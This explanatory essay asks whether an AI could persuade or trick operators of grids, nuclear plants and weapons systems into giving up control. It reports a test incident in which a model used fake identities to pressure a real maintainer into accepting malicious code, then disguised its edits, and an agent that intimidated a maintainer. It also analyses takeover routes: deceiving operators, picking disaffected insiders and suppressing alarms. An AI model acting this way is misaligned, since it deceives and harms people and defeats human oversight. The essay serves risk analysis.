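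The models were meant to help, so a deliberate persuader would probably achieve more than 10.3%. But the participants got fewer than half of the questions right unaided, and many of them were probably not practising doctors. Grid operators would more often start with a correct view of their own equipment, which also limits the comparison with them.

The studies suggest that expertise protects people more when they are better able to judge the specific claim. Primary care physicians see rashes every week, but a complicated invented case gives them less to go on, so the AI's suggestion counts for more. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways. It fits the contrast between Valium and Astroten, and also the quiz experiments, in which people who could not check an AI's answers kept trusting it.

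### Consultants who argued back

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants challenged an AI's advice. They tracked 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

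Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes the replies as escalating in three steps. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 gave more statistics and other information to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and stressed how much effort it was making, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its credibility and references to what "we" had worked out together. Some of its apologies shifted the blame, for instance by expressing regret for the confusion and then pointing out that the user had supplied no financial data.

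The consultants were using GPT-4 as an ordinary work tool, so this pressure arose without anyone trying to build a persuasive AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the first step as flooding users with data and analyses they had not requested. This resembles the fact-heavy approach that worked best in the political experiments.

Randazzo thinks that people in this position are either persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the answer. The study gives better evidence of the pressure than of people giving in to it, because the researchers classified how GPT-4 responded to challenges and did not measure how often those challenges failed. To measure that, they would have needed a second group of consultants whose AI answered the same questions neutrally, and a count of how many in each group kept a bad recommendation.

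Such a count would also require a recommendation that everyone could recognise as bad. Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the task had a correct answer, and adds that a business student might equally defend a reasonable choice against a professor. He also points out that the model dates from 2023. Accounts differ on the study's size. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, which may include everyone who took part in the project, while the 72 may be those who challenged the model.

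The researchers recommend that employees check facts outside the chat, since asking an AI to justify itself mostly produces more justification. This advice holds regardless of how often the consultants gave in. Grid operators are better placed to follow it than consultants are, as long as their instrument readings don't come through the same AI.

### What nobody has tested on operators

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can persuade security staff, intelligence analysts, or licensed operators of power grids, nuclear plants or weapons systems to act against their duty. The nearest substitutes use AI in place of human operators. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), AI agents run a simulated nuclear control room while attackers try to mislead them. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) also uses language models to simulate control-room crews, and attributes many team failures to pressure from authority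 and to crew members keeping quiet about their doubts. That fits the hospital research, but the simulated operators, unlike real ones, do not risk losing a licence.

Doctors are an imperfect stand-in for operators. In all of these studies they were free to accept the AI's advice, and accepting good advice was usually right. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence of how an operator might misdiagnose a fault than of whether they would ignore the rule about a second signature. The closest evidence on rule-breaking is still Rank and Jacobson's experiment. Its 18 nurses knew the drug, could consult colleagues and had good reason to refuse, and the persuader was a human who made one telephone call.

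## Tricking an operator and getting one to do harm knowingly

None of the nurses who set out to give Dr Smith's overdose seems to have expected it to harm the patient, so the experiment does not show what they would have done if they had thought the dose would be fatal.

### One breaker, opened twice

Opening a circuit breaker on a power grid cuts the current to everything it feeds. Suppose an operator gets a message, apparently from the shift supervisor, that a repair crew is working on a line that should be dead and that the breaker feeding it must be opened at once. The operator opens it, and a hospital loses power. There was no crew, and the supervisor hadn't sent the message. The operator was deceived and acted out of concern for the crew.

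In knowing compliance, the operator knows that there is no crew, that the breaker feeds a hospital, and that whoever is asking wants the hospital to lose power. The operator opens the breaker anyway, perhaps for money, out of anger at the employer, or for a cause.

The outcome for the hospital is the same, but the defences that could have prevented it are quite different:

| Defence | If the operator is deceived | If the operator knows |
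|---|---|---|
| Calling the supervisor back on a known number | Exposes the lie | Useless, because the operator already knows the truth |
| Independent instrument readings | Can show what the breaker really feeds | Useless, for the same reason |
| Conscience | May push the operator to comply | The main obstacle for most people |
| Threat of dismissal or prison | Weak, because the act seems proper | Strong for anyone who expects to be caught |
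| Background checks on staff | Little use | Can reveal debts, grievances and divided loyalties |
| A second authorised person | Works unless the lie fools both | Works unless both are willing |

A liar can exploit an operator's conscience, which doubters often rely on to protect dangerous systems. The more the first operator cares about other people, the faster they will act to save the crew.

Many realistic cases fall between the two. An operator might know that a rule forbids opening the breaker without a second signature, but open it anyway because a false alarm indicates that the crew will die within seconds. The operator breaks the rule knowingly but is deceived about the harm. An AI would have good reason to try this approach, because once the operator believed one false claim, their own morals would lead them to break the rule.

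Whether an AI would need an operator to comply knowingly depends on what the operator can see. A lie about the hospital fails if the control-room map shows the hospital on that line. A plan with dozens of steps spread over several weeks is harder to disguise than flipping a single switch, because each step gives the operator another chance to notice that something is wrong.

### Impersonating a colleague

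Criminals have repeatedly fooled employees who had jobs to lose. In September 2023 intruders broke into the systems of the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly after phoning its IT help desk and posing as an employee. Slot machines and digital room keys stopped working, and MGM told investors to expect a loss of about $100 million. The British retailer Marks & Spencer suffered a similar attack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit by about £300 million.

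Help-desk staff control who regains access to an account, but their employers judge them mostly on how quickly they help people who are locked out. When a caller sounds like a frustrated colleague, helping seems like part of the job. The callers in both cases were human, as far as anyone has disclosed.

AI played a larger part in the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. The employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. People planned the fraud and used AI to produce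 the faces and voices. According to the Hong Kong police, the criminals had probably prepared the videos in advance and there was little real conversation.

The Arup employee was rightly suspicious and saw further evidence before paying, but that evidence came through a channel the criminals controlled. A call to the finance chief's usual number would probably have ended the fraud. An operator might not have that option if the AI making the request also ran the control room's telephones and messages.

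These cases show that impersonation can work against large companies, but not how often it works. Companies rarely publish how many suspicious calls their help desks turned away.

### How often AI-written phishing works

Phishing experiments do count the failures. For *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 people and recorded who clicked on a link. Spear phishing targets a particular person, using details about them. A newer and far larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), covered about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing-awareness training.

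| Share of recipients who clicked | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% | 3.9% |
| AI-written, personalised | 54% | 10.0% |
| Human-written, personalised | 54% | 24.2% |

In the smaller study AI matched human experts, and in the larger one people did more than twice as well as AI. Part of this difference probably comes from how people wrote the emails. In the smaller study, the experts wrote a single email for everyone in their group of roughly 25, while the AI researched each recipient separately, according to the 2024 version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. In the larger study, Czybik and colleagues wrote their human emails individually.

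The larger study is also the better guide to how often such emails succeed. The smaller one had about 25 people in a group, so its result of 54% is compatible with a true rate from roughly a third to three-quarters. Its participants had also signed up for targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card, so they were expecting messages from strangers.

AI's clear advantage was its low cost. Czybik and colleagues estimated that personalising an email cost about $0.03, so each click cost about $0.30 at a click rate of 10%. They used free models run locally and only the first five search results for each person, and regard their figures as a lower bound. Both experiments used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, which might do better. But the results don't show AI beating experts at phishing the way it beat debaters and fundraisers in conversation.

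More information about a target was not always an advantage. In the larger experiment, people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often. One reason might be that each added detail is another chance to get something wrong. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write emails to 180 American workers using four levels of detail about their jobs. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. Each extra level raised the odds that they would say they'd click by 28%, so going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the odds:

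1.28³ ≈ 2.1.

Survey respondents found an email more believable when it included accurate details about their role and projects, and more suspicious when the details were wrong or vague. As the emails became more detailed, respondents who said they wouldn't click also became less likely to say they would report the email and more likely to say they would delete it. That would be a problem for an employer, because deleting an email doesn't warn anyone else. People might behave differently with a real inbox. Still, an AI that already handled a company's schedules and messages would have information about who works with whom, so it would make fewer of the mistakes that aroused suspicion.

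Clicks can also exaggerate an attacker's success. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) was a field study of emails that seemed to come from inside a large organisation. For one type of message, 17.6% of recipients clicked when AI wrote it and 9.8% when a person did. Most of that lead disappeared when it came to entering data, the step that would have given the attacker something useful. The AI version got data from 6.6% of recipients (15 people) and the human version from 5.3% (12 people).

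In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and Carvalho (2024) built a system that held phone conversations in an AI voice and tested it in a controlled experiment with 240 participants. Many gave it sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls.

AI can also help the defence. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to screen 381 emails, it flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the genuine ones. But only 18 of the emails were genuine, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 15%, and at that rate busy staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

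None of these experiments asked anyone to do something as serious as opening a breaker. But an attacker who obtains an operator's login may be able to open one without asking the operator. In that case, the operator's conscience can't prevent the harm, because the operator doesn't decide whether to open the breaker.

### Pressure on the maintainer of xz

Persistence can achieve what a single phone call can't. The file-compression program xz is part of most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time and decided which changes to accept.

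In late 2021 an account using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to xz. The following spring, other accounts complained on the public mailing list that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to let somebody else help run it. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Over the next several months he gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions.

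In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz containing a backdoor, hidden code that could have let an attacker into a great many computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it a month later after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the campaign from public messages. Nobody has established who was behind Jia Tan. Investigators widely suspect that the complaining accounts were part of the plot, but this is also unproven.

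Collin knew that he was sharing control, and sharing it with a capable volunteer was a sensible decision. He was deceived about who the volunteer was, not talked into doing harm, and the pressure made the decision harder to put off. Unlike the gatekeepers in the AI-box games, he was tired and needed help, which he would have given up by refusing.

The campaign took more than two years and a lot of competent programming. It is hard for a human attacker to stay patient for that long. An AI could do the programming and keep up several identities at once without getting bored.

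### Claude Mythos 5 and another maintainer

An AI made a cruder attempt of this kind in July 2026, without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* reports that a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs involved such actions.

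In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted the code for approval, researched the people who maintained the project, and used several fake identities to press one of them to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, had opened it in a secure, isolated environment. The maintainer refused to approve it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

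Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had never before seen one of its models use this sort of social engineering on real people.

The attempt failed for reasons that would encourage a skeptic. The maintainer was deciding about something others could inspect, and at least one of them did. Mythos 5 had also done no earlier useful work on the project, while Jia Tan had contributed for months before the pressure began. All the unsanctioned behaviour AISI found took place within four days.

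But this was one gatekeeper resisting one attempt, so the incident is stronger evidence that an AI may try to deceive a gatekeeper than of how often it would succeed. AISI considered the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier to stop a more capable model. Researchers planned the deception in the phishing experiments, whereas Mythos 5 arrived at it while trying to finish a difficult task. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but the model also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct.

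Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether this was an honest mistake. They restarted the task in a simulation, just before the model submitted its code, and added notes to its summary of earlier work indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four notes, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 notes. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 attempts.

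Timing may explain some of this. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replayed the run from early points and found that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays that started midway through the attack or later, a similar edit increased how often the model stopped only from 2% to 5%. So the edit seems to have helped before the model began the attack, but hardly at all once the attack was well under way.

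The gap between answers and actions makes asking the AI about a request a less reliable way for an operator to check it. A model like this one might correctly explain in one conversation that a step would hurt people, yet keep working towards that step in another.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. The improvement may not be real, because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected they were being tested for this behaviour. GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, so its figure is also hard to interpret.

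Anthropic (2026) describes another incident, in which an autonomous AI agent tried to intimidate a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library. After he rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. He knew what the agent wanted and why he had refused, so giving in would have been a knowing choice.

### People who did harm knowingly

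Espionage provides the best records of vetted people who betrayed their duty and knew it. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 173 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2007. About four million people hold US security clearances. If that number had been constant and every spy had held one, the rate would have been

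173 ÷ 61 years ÷ 4,000,000 people ≈ 0.7 per million per year.

This is a rough estimate. The number of clearances changed over the years, some of the spies had no clearance, and the count leaves out anyone who was never caught. But even if the true number of spies were ten times as high, knowing betrayal would still be extremely rare.

Most cleared people never receive a serious approach, so that rate is not the chance of persuading one to become a spy. If foreign services seriously approached 300 people a year and recruited three, their success rate would be 1%, which is far more worrying than one in a million. Nobody outside those services knows the real number of approaches. The low rate shows that very few people betray their employers under ordinary conditions, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a skilled recruiter could speak to everyone.

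Herbig found that two-thirds of the spies who began after 1990 had volunteered rather than been recruited. John Walker, one of the most damaging volunteers, was a US Navy warrant officer who was short of money when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in the late 1960s. He ran a spy ring until 1985.

Money mattered less to the spies who began after 1990. Of these, 80% received no payment, and divided loyalties were a more common motive than before. Ursula Wilder, a CIA psychologist, argued in *The Psychology of Espionage and Leaking in the Digital Age* (2017) that spying usually requires a disordered personality, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity together. A recruiter can look for someone with the disorder and the crisis, and may be able to make the crisis worse, but does not create either.

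Recruitment can take years, and the speed seems to depend heavily on the target. Ana Montes was already angry about US policy in Central America, so nobody had to change her opinions. A fellow graduate student who worked for Cuba knew this and approached her in 1984. The next year she travelled to Cuba and took a job at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she spied until 2001. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who had fallen behind on his mortgage, heard from a Chinese recruiter through LinkedIn in February 2017 and was passing on secrets by May.

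People who sabotage their own workplace resemble the volunteers. *Insider Threat Study* (Michelle Keeney and colleagues, 2005), a report for the Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in American organisations. The saboteur had left the organisation in 59% of the cases, and revenge was a motive in 84%. A dismissal or a dispute at work had usually triggered the sabotage.

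Persuasion did play a part in the 1982 bombing of South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station. Rodney Wilkinson, who worked there, had taken plans of the site to the African National Congress, the movement fighting apartheid. The organisation persuaded him to go back and plant the bombs himself, which he did before the plant began operating. Like Montes, he already supported the cause. But he had at first offered only documents, so the persuasion seems to have made a real difference to what he was willing to do.

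Fewer people would probably be willing to black out a hospital than to spy. Most spies hand over information and never see who gets hurt, but an operator who blacked out a hospital would know about the victims straight away, and so would investigators reading the control-room log. Some people would still do it. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot with a history of severe depression locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board, though no one is known to have urged him to do it.

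Bribery works more easily where the harm is less direct and the staff have less to lose. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid some of its overseas support workers to copy customers' data. Those workers knew the criminals weren't entitled to it. The case is better evidence of what a bribed help-desk contractor might do than of what a grid operator might do.

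### Which parts an AI could supply

An AI could certainly handle the correspondence with an insider. In 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer who worked on reactors for US Navy submarines, mailed a sample of secret documents to a foreign government and offered to sell more. That government gave the package to the FBI, and an agent posing as its representative wrote to him by encrypted email. Although Toebbe had a top-secret clearance and a great deal to lose, he and the agent arranged everything in writing and never met before his arrest in October 2021.

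Written messages alone did not persuade Toebbe, who was wary of a trap and wanted proof that he was dealing with the right government. The FBI arranged a signal at a building in Washington connected with that country and paid him $10,000 in cryptocurrency before he made his first delivery, about six months after the first email. An AI with access to money could make such a payment, but arranging the signal would be harder without human helpers.

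People outside secure institutions have needed much less reassurance. In 2024 a group of men burned down a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine after one of them arranged the attack with Russia's Wagner Group over the messaging app Telegram. An AI could have written the messages from the Russian side. Such recruits can commit arson, but they have no access to a control room.

An AI could also conceal who was asking. In 2009 an FBI agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer approached Stewart Nozette, a scientist who had held high-level clearances, and Nozette agreed to sell secrets almost immediately. He knew he was betraying his country but was wrong about who the buyer was. An AI could pose as a government, a criminal gang or a political movement, depending on what the target already sympathised with. The FBI was already investigating Nozette, so his case shows how quickly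 a well-chosen target can agree but is not evidence of how the average employee would respond.

AI could probably help most with choosing the target. A human intelligence officer can get to know only a few people at a time, while an AI that read an organisation's messages could look for debts, grievances and signs of personal crisis among thousands of employees. Searching for such people would fit the results of the petition experiments, where most of the extra signatures gained through persuasion came from people who already agreed.

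Mass approaches have a drawback that the earlier calculations about trying many operators left out, because people who refuse may also raise the alarm. Let p be the chance that a person agrees when approached, and r the chance that they report it. The AI keeps approaching people until one or the other happens. The chance that it finds an accomplice before anyone reports it is

p ÷ (p + r).

Suppose, to use invented figures, that one person in 1,000 would agree and 5% would report the approach. The AI then has about a 2% chance of finding an accomplice before someone reports it. If it chose people well enough that 5% would agree, the chance would rise to 50%. Approaching more people wouldn't raise the chance in this model.

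The formula assumes that the first report ends the campaign. But a report might go unread, or staff might blame an outside criminal. Anonymous phishing gangs survive thousands of reports because they have little to lose. An AI working inside the organisation has more to lose, since its owners could investigate it and shut it down.

The hardest task would be convincing a loyal, settled operator that blacking out a hospital is right. The spies' recruiters mostly avoided that task by finding people who were already discontented, and an AI could do the same. Deceiving a loyal operator would also be easier than corrupting them, and someone who has been fooled doesn't know there is anything to report. But a willing accomplice, once found, would be more useful, because they could keep helping after the first blackout, when a deceived operator would be talking to investigators.

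## Could operators of critical infrastructure be talked into giving up control?

An accomplice is only as useful as the controls they can reach. The argument that an AI could take over dangerous machinery by talking to the people who run it therefore needs more than one willing operator. It has five premises:

1. AI is more persuasive than expert humans.
2. Its skill carries over to people who have reasons to refuse and who know that the act is harmful.
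3. It can reach those people.
4. Enough of them comply.
5. Nothing blocks the act or quickly reverses it.

The first premise holds for text conversations about policy and small donations. No experiment has tested the second directly. The other three depend less on AI than on how people have built the machinery and organised the work.

The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts add up. Somebody who accepted the first, and gave each of the others an even chance once the earlier ones held, would put the conclusion at

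0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%.

That would be the chance of only one route to disaster. An AI could also trick an operator into a harmful step, which doesn't require the second premise, or break into the control system, which may not require an operator.

### How persuasive an AI could become

The second premise depends partly on whether persuasion has a limit. If it doesn't, a later AI might corrupt a loyal operator even if today's AI can't. The table below shows an informal scale of persuasive ability, with a last column added to give an example of what each level might mean in a control room.

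| Level | Comparable to | What an operator might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Someone less convincing than a friend or a fairly good salesperson | Accept a clear explanation of a fault |
| 2. Ordinary human | A friend who really wants something, or the best salesperson at a local car dealer | Skip a check as a favour |
| 3. Charismatic leader | The most persuasive people in history | Abandon a career for the AI's cause |
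| 4a. Mass charisma | A leader of that kind who could tailor the appeal to each of a huge number of people | Act together with accomplices at many other sites |
| 4b. Hypnotic power | No known human | Do something completely out of character, for no reason that anyone can understand |
| 5. Complete control | Nothing known | Make any movement the AI chooses |

A sceptic can accept everything up to 4a and still doubt the rest, mainly because intelligence can't make up for a narrow enough channel. A chess program that beats every human would still lose to a mediocre player if it could move only half its pieces, and an AI that can send only text or sound is restricted in a similar way. To control someone's behaviour exactly, it would have to learn enough about that person's brain to predict it, then send enough information through their eyes and ears to steer it. Brains may be too chaotic for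 that, just as the weather is too chaotic to forecast a month ahead.

Scientists have triggered seizures in rats by activating chosen neurons, but they had to alter the cells and shine light on the exposed brain. Causing a seizure is also much cruder than causing a deliberate act. Researchers can construct innocent-looking inputs that make an AI model produce a particular output, which suggests that something similar might work on people. But such inputs are easiest to construct when researchers know the model's internal settings, and nobody has equivalent knowledge of a person's brain.

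The limits of hypnosis are another reason to doubt that operators could be talked into giving up control. Hypnosis works on suggestible people who are ready for it, and hypnotists can't make even them do just anything. Getting better at influencing willing people may help little with unwilling ones, just as a good car dealer still can't sell to somebody who doesn't want a car.

Even the success of charismatic leaders may depend heavily on circumstances. Rasputin gained great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife, largely because they believed he could help their haemophiliac son. He did not win over others in the Russian elite, some of whom murdered him. If persuasiveness were a skill that worked anywhere, more politicians might have risen to power repeatedly in unrelated settings, but few have. Human persuaders can also offer friendship, status or a job, while an AI limited to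 words has less to offer.

These arguments are strong against level 5, but they give less reason to think a dangerous system is safe, because an attacker can choose the weakest target and needs to succeed only once. Rasputin, for example, failed with many powerful Russians but succeeded with the country's ruler.

People who expect superpersuasion also point out that different listeners are persuaded by different kinds of people. One operator might ignore a preacher but trust a blunt engineer, and another might do the opposite. An AI that could adopt whichever manner suited the listener would be more persuasive than any individual human, even if it used no new techniques. Personalisation produced only small gains in the political experiments, which gives this idea little support, though those models knew only a few facts about each person.

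The dispute over the top of the scale matters less than it might seem, because an AI at level 3 would be dangerous wherever one well-chosen operator can do great harm alone. Elsewhere, even an AI at level 4b might be unable to cause such harm unless it could reach several people.

### The power grid

An operator in a grid control room can open and close circuit breakers and redirect power from one line to another. Grid companies plan their high-voltage networks to survive the sudden loss of any one major line or generator, and automatic relays disconnect faulty equipment faster than a person could. One bad decision on an ordinary day should therefore have only local effects. Those could still be serious for a hospital that loses power, although hospitals usually have their own generators.

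A real attack gives a rough idea of what would happen if operators at several companies did whatever an attacker wanted. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and locked the operators out. They then used the companies' control software to open breakers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the SANS Institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), reports that the intruders disconnected at least 27 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power.

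An operator could have given each of those breaker commands. The intruders also did things that would have been beyond most operators. They wiped computers and ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so that nobody could close the breakers remotely. They had also arranged for the backup power supply at one company to fail, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not get through.

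Even so, the companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. SANS and E-ISAC rated the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low. But all three companies were still working under constraints two months later, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The US government has since blamed Russian state hackers.

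The intruders had deceived office staff but had not persuaded the operators of anything. More than six months before the blackout, the staff received emails that seemed to come from a trusted source, with Word and Excel files attached. A message in the files encouraged them to click a button that let a hidden program run. SANS and E-ISAC concluded that the intruders used this program to steal passwords and then worked their way into the control network, while CISA only suspected that the program played a role. If the fuller account is right, the decisive trick worked on people who had no authority over the breakers, and better training for the operators would not have stopped it.

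One of the study's recommendations, dividing control of a company's network between workstations, would also limit what a persuaded operator could do. One workstation might control only the eastern breakers, for example, and another only the western ones. Intruders might get around this by sending commands straight to the equipment, but an operator at the eastern workstation usually couldn't. To get the whole network switched off, an AI would need to persuade people at both workstations.

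An AI might also do harm by getting operators to do nothing. In August 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio electricity company, and its operators did not realise they were losing transmission lines. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An AI that summarises alarms could keep operators similarly unaware by leaving out the important one. A rule requiring a second signature would not prevent this, because operators don't need one to carry on as normal.

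### One man and a sewage system

Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, controlled its 142 sewage pumping stations by radio. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss describe how one person used the system against its owners in 2000 without having to persuade anyone.

Vitek Boden had spent about two years as site supervisor for the contractor that installed the equipment. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down. He then drove around the area with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's control computers, sending false commands to the pumping stations at least 46 times. Pumps stopped and alarms failed to report. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

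The spill was only around 2% of the roughly 35 million litres the system treated on an average day, but it killed marine life and turned a creek black. CyOTE (2025), a case study from a US national laboratory, reports that the council spent A$176,000 putting things right and the contractor spent more than A$500,000.

The faults went on for about ten weeks. Engineers first blamed installation mistakes and reinstalled all the software before concluding that someone was interfering. One investigator traced the bad messages to pumping station 14, which proved to be working properly. He changed its number to 3, so that any later message from "station 14" had to be false, but the intruder switched to another number. Police eventually found the equipment in Boden's car. Abrams and Weiss give two versions of why police stopped him, one that he was already under surveillance and the other that he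 had committed a traffic offence. He received a two-year prison sentence.

The Maroochy case is a reason for caution about the fifth premise, because a harmful act that looks like a fault can continue for weeks if everyone thinks it is an accident and nobody tries to block it. However, Maroochy had no defences against computer attacks, and a modern operator should have better records of who sent which command.

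Boden was also no longer an employee of either organisation, so he could not be dismissed and no colleague had to countersign his commands. The attack did require unusual knowledge. Witnesses at his trial said the intruder knew the system better than even the council's technical staff were likely to. An AI could supply some of that knowledge to an angry person who lacked it, simply by answering questions and without having to win the person over. There are presumably far more angry people without such expertise than with it.

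### A nuclear power plant

A reactor operator who wanted to cause an accident would have to defeat equipment designed to allow for human error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactors to have a shutdown system that automatically inserts the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction. Interlocks also restrict how and in what order operators can move the rods, according to NRC review guidance.

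NRC (2013) requires the shutdown system to keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction in the controls on the reaction. The NRC also requires pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, to have separate equipment of a different kind that automatically starts a backup water supply if the shutdown system fails. Its design criteria require the reactor's physics to counteract a rapid rise in the reaction.

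Shutting down the reactor is the only drastic action that a nuclear plant makes easy. The grid then loses a large power station, which could matter when electricity is scarce, but shutting down is usually the safe choice for the reactor.

Automatic protection can still fail if operators override it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half of the core melted, although the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

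An indicator wrongly suggested to those operators that the valve had closed, though nobody was trying to mislead them. An AI that controlled what operators saw could try to create the same false impression on purpose.

Reliability screening targets disloyal or unstable staff. Before anyone can enter the sensitive areas of an American nuclear plant alone, the plant has to check their background and criminal record, test them for drugs and have a psychologist assess them. Supervisors then watch for changes in behaviour. This should remove some of the people a recruiter would look for.

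Some of the details may change, because in 2026 the NRC proposed new rules on licensing and safety oversight as part of a wholesale revision of its regulations.

### Nuclear weapons

An AI that persuaded one officer to launch American land-based missiles would achieve almost nothing, because launch officers have very little power to act alone. Both officers in a two-person crew must act together, and normally a second crew at another site must also send the launch command. The crews need codes that arrive with a valid order. The military screens everyone with such duties and can remove them if doubts arise about their health, judgement or behaviour.

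The protection is much weaker at the top of the chain of command. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, a policy that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* dates to 1948. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, the president may take advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and changes more often than to refusal.

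The president gives the order to launch nuclear weapons after reading out codes from a card. The codes confirm the president's identity, but they can't show whether the president has understood the situation or been misled. If early-warning systems detected incoming missiles, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

An AI that wanted a launch would therefore be more likely to succeed by misleading one president than by corrupting several crews. The third and fourth premises would then concern one person whom few systems can reach, and the AI would most likely use a false warning rather than argue for nuclear war. False alarms occurred during the Cold War, and no president launched in response. The Congressional Research Service reports a dispute over how reassuring this is. Critics of rapid launch think time pressure could turn a false alarm into a war. Defenders of rapid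 launch reply that a president can wait for more information and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

AI already helps produce the information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who noted that the US military uses older kinds of AI to combine early-warning data. It was unclear whether anyone was considering systems that generate text, such as ChatGPT. Much of the equipment was too old to support modern AI, which gives the government some time to decide where to allow it.

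Under a US law passed for the 2025 fiscal year, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. A person must therefore still carry out a launch, but they could meet that requirement while acting on an AI's mistaken or deceptive warning. The workshop's participants pointed to research showing that people follow instructions from machines even when they can see good reasons not to. They were less worried about uses in which people have time to check the AI's output.

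### Reaching enough people

The number of people an AI would have to persuade depends on the system. It might need to persuade one person to cause a local blackout. For a missile launch, it might need to persuade several crew members, or only the president, who could order the launch.

An AI's access to operators also varies. An AI outside the control room has to phone or email people who can ignore it, and its owners or the police may be looking for it.

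Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one approach in 100 succeeds and the AI makes 200. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

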